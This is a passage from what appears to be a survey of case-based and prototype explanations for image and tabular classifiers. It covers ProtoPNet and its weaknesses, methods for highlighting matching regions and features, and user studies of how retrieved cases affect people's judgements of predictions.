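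The flagging method also failed in an informative way when PCX accepted a blurred picture from an unrelated dataset as a typical Windsor tie. The picture matched the nearest prototype on a concept for blur, which the network had learned because many of its training photographs of ties had low resolution. Showing this concept with the prototype exposed the fault in the classifier; the photograph of a tie alone would not have explained the match.

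The user chooses the number of prototypes. More prototypes describe the class in finer detail and assign images more accurately, but their centres change more when the training data change. The clouds are also hard to estimate. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, so the full matrix for one cloud contains 131,328 separate numbers, while an ImageNet class has about 1,300 training photographs. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with few images. A hospital with 40 scans of a rare disease would do better to retrieve individual scans or use straight-line distance to a centre. On the bird networks, straight-line distance averaged 97.1%, close to the full method.

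### Concepts that aren't single channels

Treating each channel as one concept is a simplification. If a channel responds to both red feathers and red cars, two images can match on it for different reasons, just as they can when compared by pixels. PCX can also use directions that combine several channels, but Dreyer and colleagues say that the best choice for human understanding is still an open question.

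Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, find such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a larger network's activations from a few active concepts at a time. They measure how much each concept contributes to the similarity of two images by removing it from one image and then from the other:

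e_k = [s(a, b) − s(a without k, b)] + [s(a, b) − s(a, b without k)]

where a and b are the two images' activations and s is the similarity score. With 1,500 concepts, a simple linear formula could recover the similarity scores of new pairs from these contributions, accounting for more than 87% of their variation. The researchers also use the contributions to retrieve images that are similar for similar reasons.

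Like the maps in X-MIR and CheXtriev, these contributions explain a similarity score, not a predicted class. Explaining a classifier would require measuring each concept's effect on the class score and comparing those effects between images. The concepts also leave out position, and Roberts and colleagues say this is why swapping concepts between two images can't fully reproduce their original similarity. Comparing images by these concepts would therefore miss positional information that a model may use, for example, to distinguish a rider on a horse from a rider beside one.

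## Showing which parts of the query and the case match

When an explanation shows only a whole retrieved case, the user has to guess which similarities mattered. Two photographs of woodpeckers, for example, can have similar head shapes, wing patterns, background bark or lighting. Concept-relevance prototypes narrow the possibilities to a few channels, but marking the matching parts of both pictures, or the matching columns in two rows of a table, is more direct.

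### A classifier that compares image patches

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, made the comparison of parts the classifier's own method. Their network, ProtoPNet, learns prototypes that each represent a small piece of a training image, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It classifies a new image by how closely its parts resemble them. They tested it mainly on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, where it works as follows:

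1. A convolutional network turns the image into a 7 × 7 grid of cells. Each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 activations that describe roughly that part of the image.
2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The network calculates the distance between every prototype and every cell, and converts it to a similarity score.
3. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest score among the 49 cells.
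4. A final linear layer multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up to get a total for each class.

The score for a prototype p on an image x is

g(x) = max over cells z of log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)]

where ε is a very small number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The score is close to zero for distant cells and rises steeply as a cell approaches the prototype. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the head prototype of that species scored 3.954 and the head prototype of Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447. Ignoring ε, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

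The last step is linear, so each prototype contributes exactly its score times its weight to a class total, and no separate attribution method is needed to calculate these contributions. In one example, ProtoPNet correctly classifies a red-bellied woodpecker partly because the bird's head scores 6.499 against a prototypical head and its wing scores 4.392 against a prototypical wing.

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. It penalises classification errors, images with no cell near a prototype of their own class, and images with a cell near a prototype of another class. After this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not match any real picture.

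The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from any training image of the same class:

p ← the cell z, among all training images of class k, that minimises ‖z − p‖

After projection, the prototype is identical to the activations of one cell in one training photograph, so the system can show that photograph. The third stage adjusts the final weights. Each prototype begins with a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class, and training pushes the negative weights toward zero. The network then relies less on ruling out one species because the photograph shows a feature of another.

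Projection changes the model, so it could change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only slightly and the top class leads by at least 2m log[(1 + δ)(2 − δ)]. Here m is the number of prototypes per class, and δ, which is between 0 and 1, limits how far the prototypes may move. With the ten prototypes per class that they used, the required lead is always more than 13.8 points, over twice the score of the woodpecker's head, so the theorem covers only confident predictions.

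To show the match, ProtoPNet enlarges the prototype's 7 × 7 map of scores to the size of the image and draws a box around the highest-scoring 5% of pixels, in both the query and the training photograph. On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet built on two older network designs was 1.5 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate than the same networks without prototypes. With four newer designs, it was 0.3 to 3.5 points less accurate.

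### A head found on a stomach

A pair of boxes explains the match to a person only if the person would also find the two patches similar. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether patches that ProtoPNet scores as similar look similar to people, and whether ProtoPNet scores patches as similar when they look alike to people.

In their first experiment, they took a correctly classified photograph in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. They then changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, searching for changes that would lower the prototype's score at the head and raise it somewhere else. The photograph looked the same, but ProtoPNet now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher score. The predicted species didn't change in their examples, which is possible because ProtoPNet uses a prototype's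 highest score wherever in the image it occurs.

In a test on 200 correctly classified images, researchers tried to move each of the five strongest matches and counted an image as a success if at least one match moved. They succeeded on 99.5% of images with one network and 93% with another. Training the networks on deliberately altered images cut these rates to 34% and 27%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% for the first network and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the second.

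Someone has to search for such changes on purpose, and Hoffmann and colleagues say it isn't very surprising that they exist. Their second experiment is more troubling because the problem could arise by accident. They compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if a hospital or museum combined pictures from several sources. They then tested the networks on photographs compressed the same way and on the originals.

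| Base network | Trained normally, compressed test images | Trained normally, original test images | Trained with random compression, compressed test images | Trained with random compression, original test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

The two test sets differ only in the photographs of half the species, so a fall of 31 to 36 points overall means a fall of roughly 63 to 72 points on those photographs. Compression also made the task easier when the test set included it. ResNet-18 scored 80.2% with compression, compared with 75.8% when trained and tested on ordinary photographs, presumably because the artefacts showed which half of the species a bird belonged to.

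The explanations didn't show this. A box around a matching wing suggests that the pattern on the wing mattered, but the score depended heavily on traces of compression that people barely notice. ProtoPNet correctly calculated that the patches were close in the network's internal space, but the user couldn't tell in what respect they were close. The same objection seems to apply to image retrieval with COLE, which also compares weighted hidden activations.

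Compressing random training photographs from every species removed most of the problem (last two columns). Someone has to suspect compression before trying this, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that it didn't make the scores fully stable.

### Do people agree with the scores?

A more ordinary test is to ask people how similar the matched patches look. *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, did this for ProtoPNet and for ProtoTree, a related model that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. For ProtoTree, people's ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06).

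The result for ProtoPNet is less clear. *HIVE* reports rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in two tasks, neither significant, and treats the lack of a significant negative correlation as evidence of a gap. This implies that a negative correlation would have meant agreement, so both estimates are in the direction of agreement. Their p-values (0.49 and 0.12) match what ten pairs of numbers would give, which is too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship.

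*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticises the design of these tests. People are unreliable when they rate vague qualities on a fine-grained scale, and *HIVE* hid the activation values the models used. These are fair objections to the exact figures, but they don't apply to the JPEG experiment, which used no human ratings.

In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on models of this kind and concluded that the gap between the models' measure of similarity and people's remained unresolved. Many of the fixes try to give the user more clues about what a prototype means. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) show several training patches for each prototype instead of one. If the patches differ in shape but are all the same shade of blue, the user can reasonably guess that colour is what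 matters. Elhadri and colleagues point out that the user still has to guess. They also describe LucidPPN, which explicitly reports the role of colour but not of shape or texture.

Several patches can also reveal that a prototype has no single meaning. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) has users say whether a prototype's patches fall into two distinct groups and, if so, sort them. The system makes two new prototypes from the groups, and users judge whether each is more consistent than the old one. This helps when a prototype mixes beaks with branches, but not when users can't see the difference between the patches.

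Another approach is to choose prototypes that look more like the query. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) measures this with LPIPS and DISTS, two formulas designed to track human judgements of visual similarity. Across five datasets, its prototypes were on average 17% closer to the queries than those of the best competing model. The paper acknowledges that human judges would have been better. The measure also doesn't show why the model made its prediction, so a system could score well by showing photographs that look like the query in ways the model ignores.

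### Evidence from outside the box

The boxes can also mislead people about where in the image the evidence was. A cell in ProtoPNet's grid corresponds to one small square of the image, but its activations can depend on a much larger area because each convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring positions.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much the score of the strongest match depends on pixels outside the box drawn around it. They altered only those pixels, and in one example the score fell by 75%. To reduce this dependence, they pass each training image through the network a second time with everything outside the matching region hidden, and penalise any change in the map of scores. This made the explanations more stable in all four models they tested, but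 increased training time by about 40%.

Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, recommend showing the whole map of scores instead of a box. A map doesn't put a sharp edge on a gradual pattern, but it still shows where the prototype matched, not which pixels produced the match.

The problem is worse in vision transformers, newer image networks in which every patch can take in information from every other patch. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested five prototype and part-based classifiers built on them. When they painted over a part with the average colour, the existing models still assigned it 75% to 95% of its original evidence, which must have come from elsewhere in the image. They then made each model process every explained part alone. Accuracy on the bird photographs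 fell by 33 to 82 percentage points, including 40 points for a transformer version of ProtoPNet. Some of this loss probably arose because the inputs were unlike the training data, but retraining under the same restriction recovered only part of it.

Their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, processes each part separately from the start. It divides the object into up to six parts and scores each part and each pair of parts, so it can use combinations such as a particular head with a particular wing. The class score is the exact sum of these terms, and each term can use only the pixels in its own part or pair. Averaged over 11 datasets, IsoPartFormer was more accurate than the models it replaced. It also shows each part beside the same part in training images of the predicted class.

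Processing parts separately makes the claim about location true, which is an advance. It doesn't solve the problem Hoffmann and colleagues found, because every part contains traces of compression.

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to describing how two images resemble each other. It assigns each location in an image to exactly one of at most 16 part concepts, such as a wheel, and adds a separate code for the part's appearance in that image, such as the type of wheel. Two images can then match on the part, on its appearance or on both, and the system can report which. A simple classifier using this description was right 83.2% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% using the original network's features. People still have to look at examples to learn what each code means.

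### Adding regions to an ordinary retrieved case

ProtoPNet and most of its successors need their own training, so they can't explain an existing classifier. *OPAL* (2026) describes two exceptions, one by Tan and colleagues and one called EPIC, which extract part prototypes from a trained classifier without changing its predictions. An earlier method by Kenny and colleagues keeps the whole retrieved case and highlights regions in it. A retriever finds the cases, and one of two algorithms then looks for corresponding parts of the query and the case.

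The latent-based algorithm works on convolutional networks and borrows ProtoPNet's comparison of cells:

1. Run the query through the convolutional layers to get a grid of cells, as in ProtoPNet.
2. Use an activation map to score how important each cell was to the prediction, and select the most important one.
3. Retrieve the query's 50 nearest neighbours from the training set and calculate the same grid and map for each.
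4. In each neighbour, discard every cell whose importance is below a set fraction of that image's maximum.
5. Among the cells that remain, find the one whose activations are closest to those of the selected cell, and draw a box around both.

In symbols, step 5 chooses the neighbour n and position (i, j) that minimise

‖ω − C(n, i, j)‖ subject to M(n, i, j) > max(Mₙ) / α

where ω is the selected cell of the query, C holds the neighbours' cells and M their importance. With the recommended α of 5, if the most important cell in a neighbour scores 10, only cells above 2 are eligible. Without this condition, the algorithm could match a patch of sky in the query to a patch of sky that played no part in how the network classified the neighbour. Repeating the search for the next most important cells gives several matched parts.

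The superpixel algorithm is for networks without such a grid. It divides each image into about 30 superpixels, which are irregular segments of similar pixels. LIME identifies the segment of the query that mattered most. To compare it with segments of the neighbours, the algorithm hides everything except one segment, enlarges that segment to the full input size, runs it through the network and records the activations in the last hidden layer. The match is again the closest eligible segment.

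LIME would have needed more than a year to process all the training images in ImageNet, so Kenny and colleagues instead measure the importance of a neighbour's segment by the class score it gets when the rest of the image is hidden. With ten neighbours, an explanation takes about 60 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with about two seconds for the latent-based algorithm.

In one example, a network classified a photograph of a zebra as a fence. The superpixel algorithm highlights blue background and grass in that photograph and similar regions in training photographs of fences. These matching regions suggest a much more specific fault than a whole photograph of a fence would. A developer could test for that fault by replacing the background and checking whether the prediction changes.

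Kenny and colleagues describe the highlighted training regions as the places where the network learned the feature. To check that the regions matter, they covered the important parts of all the training images, trained the networks for another 2,500 steps and measured their accuracy. On bird photographs, accuracy was 45.9% after they covered the important superpixels and 61.6% after they covered random regions. On ImageNet, the figures were 65.7% and 68.4%, even though the superpixels made up about two-thirds of each image on average. The important regions are clearly useful for recognising birds, but on ImageNet they were barely more necessary than random ones. Because the test covers parts of thousands of images at once, it also can't show that the network learned a feature from the particular region in the box.

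### A pie that looks like a lemon

Kenny and colleagues then tested whether a box changes how people interpret a retrieved case. They showed 163 people 24 ImageNet photographs that a network had misclassified, plus eight correctly classified ones as attention checks. Each photograph came with the network's label and one retrieved case. People rated how strongly they agreed that the label was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

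The researchers randomly split the errors into two sets of 12, A and B. One group of people saw boxes only on set A, and the other saw them only on set B. All the boxes came from the latent-based algorithm and marked a single region, so the study didn't test explanations with several parts.

With boxes, people gave set B an average rating of 1.93 and set A an average of 1.77, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The paper takes this as evidence that highlighting affects people's judgement for certain images. But the two sets contained different photographs, both were shown with boxes, and the paper notes that set B got higher ratings in general. The boxes may therefore not have caused the difference.

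More relevant evidence comes from a later analysis of photographs for which the network's label was wrong but defensible. In one, the network classified a pot pie decorated with lemons as "lemon". The retrieved case is a lemon, and the boxes mark the flesh of the fruit in both pictures. Kenny and colleagues looked for such photographs by selecting those with average ratings above 2, and found three in set A and four in set B. The four in set B had an average rating of 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without.

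They conclude that highlighting appropriately calibrates people's sense of correctness on ambiguous images, and that cases alone don't. This interpretation makes sense for the pie. The box shows that the network was responding to lemons that really are in the picture, so a slightly more favorable rating is reasonable.

The finding is weak as a general result. The difference is a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, and the researchers chose the photographs after seeing the ratings. The p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction; a two-tailed test would give about 0.07. The researchers report the effect only for set B. The study can only compare cases with and without boxes. It can't show that cases alone had no effect, because no group saw the label without a case.

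The word "calibrates" needs more evidence too. A person is well calibrated if their ratings are high for good labels and low for bad ones. In this study the ratings rose for labels that were officially wrong, which would also happen if the boxes made people too trusting. To distinguish better calibration from excessive trust, the researchers would have needed to have independent judges rate how defensible each label was, then check whether the boxes brought participants' ratings closer to those judgements.

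### Shared features in two rows of a table

In a table, the parts to mark are columns. *Alike Parts* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) presents a way to choose them for random forests. The method first selects a small set of training examples as prototypes, then explains a query by showing its nearest prototype. Two examples count as close if they end up in the same leaf in many of the forest's trees. The method then highlights the features that had a large attribution for both the query and the prototype.

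It calculates feature attributions φ for both, for example with SHAP. An optional step puts them on a common scale by dividing each squared attribution by the sum of the squares:

φ̂ᵢ(x) = φᵢ(x)² / Σₖ φₖ(x)²

It then multiplies the two results, wᵢ = φ̂ᵢ(q) · φ̂ᵢ(p), where q is the query and p the prototype. In the simplest version, it highlights every feature whose product is above average. Multiplication makes sense because the product is large only if both numbers are fairly large. A feature that mattered a lot to the query but not at all to the prototype gets zero.

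The paper illustrates this with an apple from the Apple Quality dataset. The first two columns of numbers are the published attributions, and the next three follow from the formula.

| Feature | Query | Prototype | Query, rescaled | Prototype, rescaled | Product | Product as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | −2.77 | −0.97 | 0.283 | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.18 |
| Weight | −1.08 | −0.20 | 0.043 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.02 |
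| Sweetness | −1.72 | −3.07 | 0.109 | 0.450 | 0.049 | 0.27 |
| Crunchiness | 1.38 | 0.00 | 0.070 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Juiciness | 0.19 | −0.52 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Ripeness | 3.65 | 3.16 | 0.491 | 0.477 | 0.234 | 0.51 |
| Acidity | 0.31 | −0.52 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.00 |

The calculated products average 0.042. Ripeness is far above that average and sweetness is just above it, so these are the two parts that match. Size, at 0.013, is below the average and doesn't count as a match. The paper's table also highlights size, because its published products differ from the calculated ones and average 0.14.

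Size is still left out without the optional rescaling, because its plain product is 2.69, below the average of 2.78. The published selection does match another rule in the paper, which highlights the largest products and sets their number to √d, rounded up, where d is the number of features. With seven features, that rule keeps three.

This may be only a slip in an illustration, but highlighting size would suggest to the user that the model had relied on it in a similar way for both apples. In fact, size accounts for 28% of the query's rescaled total and less than 5% of the prototype's.

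The example also shows that a highlight should indicate whether the feature raised or lowered the score. The method highlights sweetness and ripeness in the same way, although sweetness has a negative attribution for both apples and ripeness has a positive one. McSherry had already objected that a shared feature can count against the prediction. Rescaling adds to the problem because squaring removes the signs, so a feature that raised the score for the query and lowered it for the prototype could count as an alike part. Showing the two attributions next to the highlighted values would solve both problems.

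Alike parts can also have quite different values. In an example from a diabetes dataset, the method highlights glucose, age and a score for family history, although the patient is 43 with a glucose level of 100 and the prototype is 33 with a level of 152. Karolczak and Stefanowski note that all three features are established risk factors, but a doctor who reads "alike" as "similar values" would be puzzled. A clearer label would be "These features mattered in both cases".

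### A term that may do the opposite of its description

Two examples can have alike parts only if the prototype set includes a suitable prototype. Karolczak and Stefanowski therefore also change how the prototypes are selected. The usual method looks for a set of prototypes P that minimises the total distance from each training example to its nearest prototype. They add a term based on the same products:

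f(P) = Σ over training examples x of min over p in P of [d(x, p) + β · fi(x, p)]

Here d is the tree distance, fi(x, p) is the sum of the products wᵢ over all features, and β is the weight of the new term. According to the paper, the term promotes diversity in the features that are important for the selected prototypes.

As printed, the formula directly penalises similar attributions when β is positive, because the sum fi is larger when an example and its prototype have similar attributions, and the procedure minimises the total. Suppose an example has rescaled attributions of (0.8, 0.2), and two candidate prototypes are equally close to it. The first has attributions of (0.8, 0.2), so fi = 0.68, and the second has (0.2, 0.8), so fi = 0.32. The second gives the lower total, so the procedure favours it, although the model relied on different features for it. This works against the purpose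 of alike parts, which is to find features that mattered to both.

The formula doesn't compare prototypes with one another, so any diversity has to arise indirectly, as it plausibly does. If most examples depend on the same two features, penalising shared importance favours prototypes that depend on other features. On the Apple Quality data, the method highlighted the features more evenly with β at 2.5 than at 0.5. The diabetes example seems to conflict with this, because more features were highlighted with the new term than without it, but it covers only a couple of patients. The paper's single term can't reward both matching attributions and diversity. Subtracting it would reward matching attributions, and a separate penalty on similarity between prototypes would reward diversity.

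### Six datasets and a p-value

To test the selected prototypes, Karolczak and Stefanowski used them as the only cases in a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier and measured its agreement with the forest, which they call fidelity. They tried three selection algorithms, each with and without the new term, and calculated the term with two attribution methods, Tree SHAP and TreeInterpreter. The averages below are over the three algorithms.

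| Dataset | Best without the term | Best with the term | Average without | Average with Tree SHAP | Average with TreeInterpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Quality | 0.932 | 0.950 | 0.835 | 0.808 | 0.885 |
| Australia Rain | 0.956 | 0.963 | 0.926 | 0.905 | 0.926 |
| Breast Cancer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.939 | 0.985 |
| Diabetes | 0.909 | 0.955 | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.881 |
| Passenger Satisfaction | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.914 |
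| Wine Quality | 0.798 | 0.867 | 0.776 | 0.813 | 0.774 |

Karolczak and Stefanowski report a trend toward higher fidelity with the new term (p ≈ 0.068), but this depends on which columns one compares. The best result with the term is higher on four datasets and equal on two. Across all 36 comparisons, however, the term raised fidelity 15 times, lowered it 15 times and made no difference six times. Average fidelity was 0.898 without the term, 0.885 with the Tree SHAP version and 0.894 with the TreeInterpreter version.

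An approximate version of their test gives exactly the reported p-value for the four differences in the best results. The approximation is poor with so few numbers, and an exact test gives 0.125, the lowest value four differences can produce. The versions with the term also had an advantage, because their two attribution methods gave them two chances at the best score on each dataset. The researchers chose the settings that gave the highest fidelity on the test data, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

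The paper's more cautious conclusion, that the term doesn't necessarily reduce fidelity, is well supported. Even without the term, the best set of prototypes for each dataset matched the forest's predictions more often than did a decision tree, logistic regression or naive Bayes model trained to imitate the forest.

Fidelity doesn't depend on which features the method highlights, so these results would be the same if it highlighted the wrong ones. Karolczak and Stefanowski leave it to future user studies to answer the central question of whether people understand a prediction better when they see which parts of the query and the case match.

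## What people conclude from retrieved cases

Researchers have tested whole retrieved cases on people more often than matching parts. Some studies measured which explanation people preferred, some measured how much people trusted the model, and others measured whether people could tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. A good result on one of these measures is weak evidence of a good result on the others. For example, the fraud analysts were more confident in their decisions when they saw feature attributions, but their decisions were no better.

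### Handwritten digits and slightly kinder ratings

Ford and colleagues ran the most direct tests of a twin system, two online experiments on MNIST digits with 349 people in total. Each person saw a series of digits with the network's classifications, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each classification was correct. Some people also saw the three nearest training images that the twin system had found. The others saw three unrelated digits with their labels, so that the screens looked alike.

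The researchers also varied the share of wrong classifications, using 3%, 30% and 60% in the first experiment (165 people) and 4%, 12%, 20% and 28% in the second (184 people). The network is right about 99% of the time, so they had to collect errors from several runs. All the errors were near misses, such as a 6 classified as a 0.

People rated errors as slightly more correct when they saw retrieved cases. The average rating was 1.82 with cases and 1.62 without them in the first experiment, and 1.40 and 1.24 in the second. Both differences were statistically significant, and their sizes, about 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, are usually considered small to moderate. Ratings of correct classifications hardly changed (4.73 and 4.67 in the first experiment).

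The cases had no significant effect on trust, which people rated in an eight-question survey at the end, but the error rate did. Ford and colleagues conclude that people trust the classifier less once errors rise above about 4%. The second experiment used 25 digits, so 4% means one error and 12% means three. People therefore lost trust somewhere between the first and third mistake in a short session, which doesn't show that they tolerate error rates up to 4% in general. Their distrust was reasonable given the digits they saw, but it underestimated a network that is right 99% of the time.

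*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies with error rates from 3% to 60%. These studies also found that cases made errors seem "less incorrect" and did not improve trust. They probably aren't independent confirmation, because the range of error rates is the same and the third study is likely to be an earlier experiment by the same group, with 20% errors, that Ford and colleagues describe.

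### Understanding or leniency?

The slightly higher ratings may be appropriate for badly drawn digits. If some zeros in the training data look like 6s, a person who sees them learns that the network was applying its training consistently. People also still recognised the errors, since an average rating of 1.82 means "wrong".

But people were asked whether the classification was correct, and calling a 6 a 0 is still wrong even if some zeros look like that 6. Ford and colleagues also asked whether each classification was reasonable. If cases helped people understand why a mistake was excusable, they should have made errors seem more reasonable, but they did not do so significantly in either experiment. The only effect the researchers found was on correct classifications, among people who saw 60% errors. This is evidence against the charitable reading, but it is not strong, because the researchers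 suspect that people interpret "reasonable" in too many ways for the measure to be reliable.

Ratings of errors also rose with the proportion of errors people saw. In the first experiment, the average rating was 1.23 among people who saw 3% errors and 1.99 among those who saw 60%, a much larger difference than the cases produced. People may relax their standards as mistakes accumulate. Another possible explanation is that the average at 3%, which seems to come from a single digit, was low because that digit was an unusually obvious mistake.

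The instructions also differed. Only the group shown cases was told that the network had learned from numbers labelled by people, and this alone might have made its mistakes seem more forgivable.

A better test of understanding would show people new digits and ask what the network will answer. Someone who has learned that the network confuses round 6s with zeros should predict that mistake. Without such a test, mild leniency seems a more likely explanation than understanding. The 2023 study of highlighted regions, in which ratings rose slightly for a pie labelled "lemon", didn't settle this question either.

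### Judging a script you can't read

Leniency does little harm when everyone can read the digits, but Ford and Keane also tested people on digits they couldn't read. They showed 96 English speakers 21 MNIST digits and 21 numerals in Kannada, a script used in the Indian state of Karnataka. The network had classified 12 in each set correctly and 9 incorrectly. Every classification came with three cases from a twin system, and people saw an average image of each numeral before they started.

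| | MNIST | Kannada |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications that people recognised as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Errors that people recognised as errors | 77% | 43% |
| Average rating of errors (5 = surely correct) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Helpfulness of the cases shown with errors (out of 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Time spent on each error | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

The 43% may understate the problem. For correct classifications, the reported totals fall slightly short of the number of answers people gave, apparently because they leave out neutral ratings of 3. If the figures for errors do the same, people who gave a Kannada error a non-neutral rating accepted it more often than they rejected it. Participants didn't slow down over these errors, and they trusted the system no less than they did with familiar digits.

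The way a twin system chooses cases could contribute to this, because a misclassified numeral tends to be shown with similar-looking examples from the wrong class. A reader of Kannada might notice that those examples are atypical, but someone who can't read it sees only a numeral and three similar shapes with the same label the network gave it.

The experiment can't confirm this because every participant saw cases, and people might have done just as badly or worse without them. For the same reason, it doesn't support Ford and Keane's conclusion that cases helped people judge correct Kannada classifications. It does show that an explanation can look much safer than it is when it is tested only on familiar material.

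### Choosing typical examples instead of close ones

Ford and Keane's next method tries to help such users by showing clearer members of the predicted class. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* describes it in six steps:

1. Use LIME on 1,000 training images of each class to find the segments that mattered most to the network.
2. Combine segments that recur or overlap into masks. A mask is a grid of ones and zeros that marks part of the picture.
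3. Check each mask with SAGE, a method related to SHAP that measures a feature's importance over a whole data set. The version here neutralises the marked segment in many images of the class and measures how much the network's confidence changes. Discard masks that make little difference.
4. Sort the remaining masks into seven groups by shape, keep the most important one in each, and remove near-duplicates.
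5. Make a prototype of the class by taking the median brightness of each pixel over all its training images.
6. When a query arrives, rank the training images of the predicted class by how far they differ from the prototype inside the masks, and show the three that differ least.

The ranking loss in the last step is

L(x) = ρ · Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ∘ (x − P_c)‖²

where x is a training image, P_c is the prototype of the predicted class c, the Mᵢ are the masks, and ρ is a constant that the researchers set to 1.

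The query affects the result only by determining the class, since it doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose one mask covers two pixels, whose values in the prototype are (1, 0). Training image A has (0.9, 0.1) there, and B has (0.4, 0.6). Their losses are 0.02 and 0.72, so the method retrieves A. It still retrieves A if the query has (0.4, 0.5), even though the query is then almost identical to B at those pixels.

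In one place the paper describes ranking every training image of the class. If that description is literal, all queries assigned to a class would get the same three pictures, and users in the paper's experiment, which covered six classes, would have seen only six sets. Elsewhere the paper describes COLE-HP retrieving a shortlist of candidates first. In that case the query has some influence on which pictures are shown, and more if the shortlist is short, but the paper doesn't give the shortlist's length.

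On either reading, the method retrieves cases that are less like precedents and more like prototypes. On average, its cases were further from the query than COLE-HP's (6.87 against 4.92) and closer to the class prototype (4.14 against 5.55).

In the experiment, 98 people judged 36 Kannada classifications, half of which were wrong. One group saw the cases COLE-HP retrieved, and the other saw the more typical cases.

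| | COLE-HP | Feature-guided selection |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of errors | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Average rating of correct classifications | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Right judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Wrong judgements | 21% | 17% |
| Time per item | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

People's ratings of errors differed by about 0.6 standard deviations, a larger effect than in the digit experiments. Their ratings of correct classifications stayed the same, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. They did not find the typical cases significantly more helpful, though, or trust the system more. A developer who asked only about helpfulness and trust would have missed the improvement.

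The printed statistics imply two more participants than the reported sample. With two groups, the second degrees of freedom for the ratings test should be N − 2, so F(1, 98) implies 100 people. The trust test, F(8, 91), implies the same number, as does the printed effect size of 0.085, which equals 9.11/(9.11 + 98). The reported sample size may be wrong, or the analysis may include two people who should have been excluded. Two people are unlikely to change the main result, which has p = 0.003.

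The cause of the improvement is less clear. No group saw randomly chosen clear examples or the prototype alone, so the LIME and SAGE masks may have added nothing. Typical cases also reveal less about the network. The odd-looking zeros retrieved for the misread 6 suggested a reason for the mistake, whereas three perfect zeros would have shown only that the network had made one.

### What people like

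In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) showed 455 people an input, the network's prediction and two explanations, and asked which explanation was better. They collected 4,970 answers about small photographs, the sentiment of tweets, spoken words and heartbeat recordings (ECGs). The retrieved cases were the training examples whose activations in the last convolutional layer were most similar to the input's, so feature attributions were not used to choose them.

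| How often people chose it when available | Photographs | Tweets | Speech | ECGs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved cases | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ heatmap | 50.8% | – | 48.1% | 42.0% |

Tweets were the only type of data on which retrieved cases did worse than another explanation method. The nearest training tweets often seemed unrelated to the query, while LIME coloured individual words as positive or negative, which is easy to check. For speech and ECGs, the researchers had to adapt heatmap methods designed for images, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

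The ECG result is a good reason not to treat preference as understanding, because people can enjoy comparing two similar traces without knowing what either one means. The researchers doubted that ordinary people could judge these predictions, so they told participants the true label in the attention-check questions. Yet the same participants preferred retrieved heartbeats almost 85% of the time.

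Jeyakumar and colleagues think heatmaps also lost votes by contradicting people's intuitions, for example by highlighting the sky to explain the prediction "airplane". Such counterintuitive highlighting can be a heatmap's most useful output. The network that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined had learned to recognise aeroplanes using a border of sky-coloured padding. A retrieved photograph of another aeroplane would have looked more sensible but hidden the problem. Jeyakumar and colleagues caution that their results don't show any method to be inherently superior.

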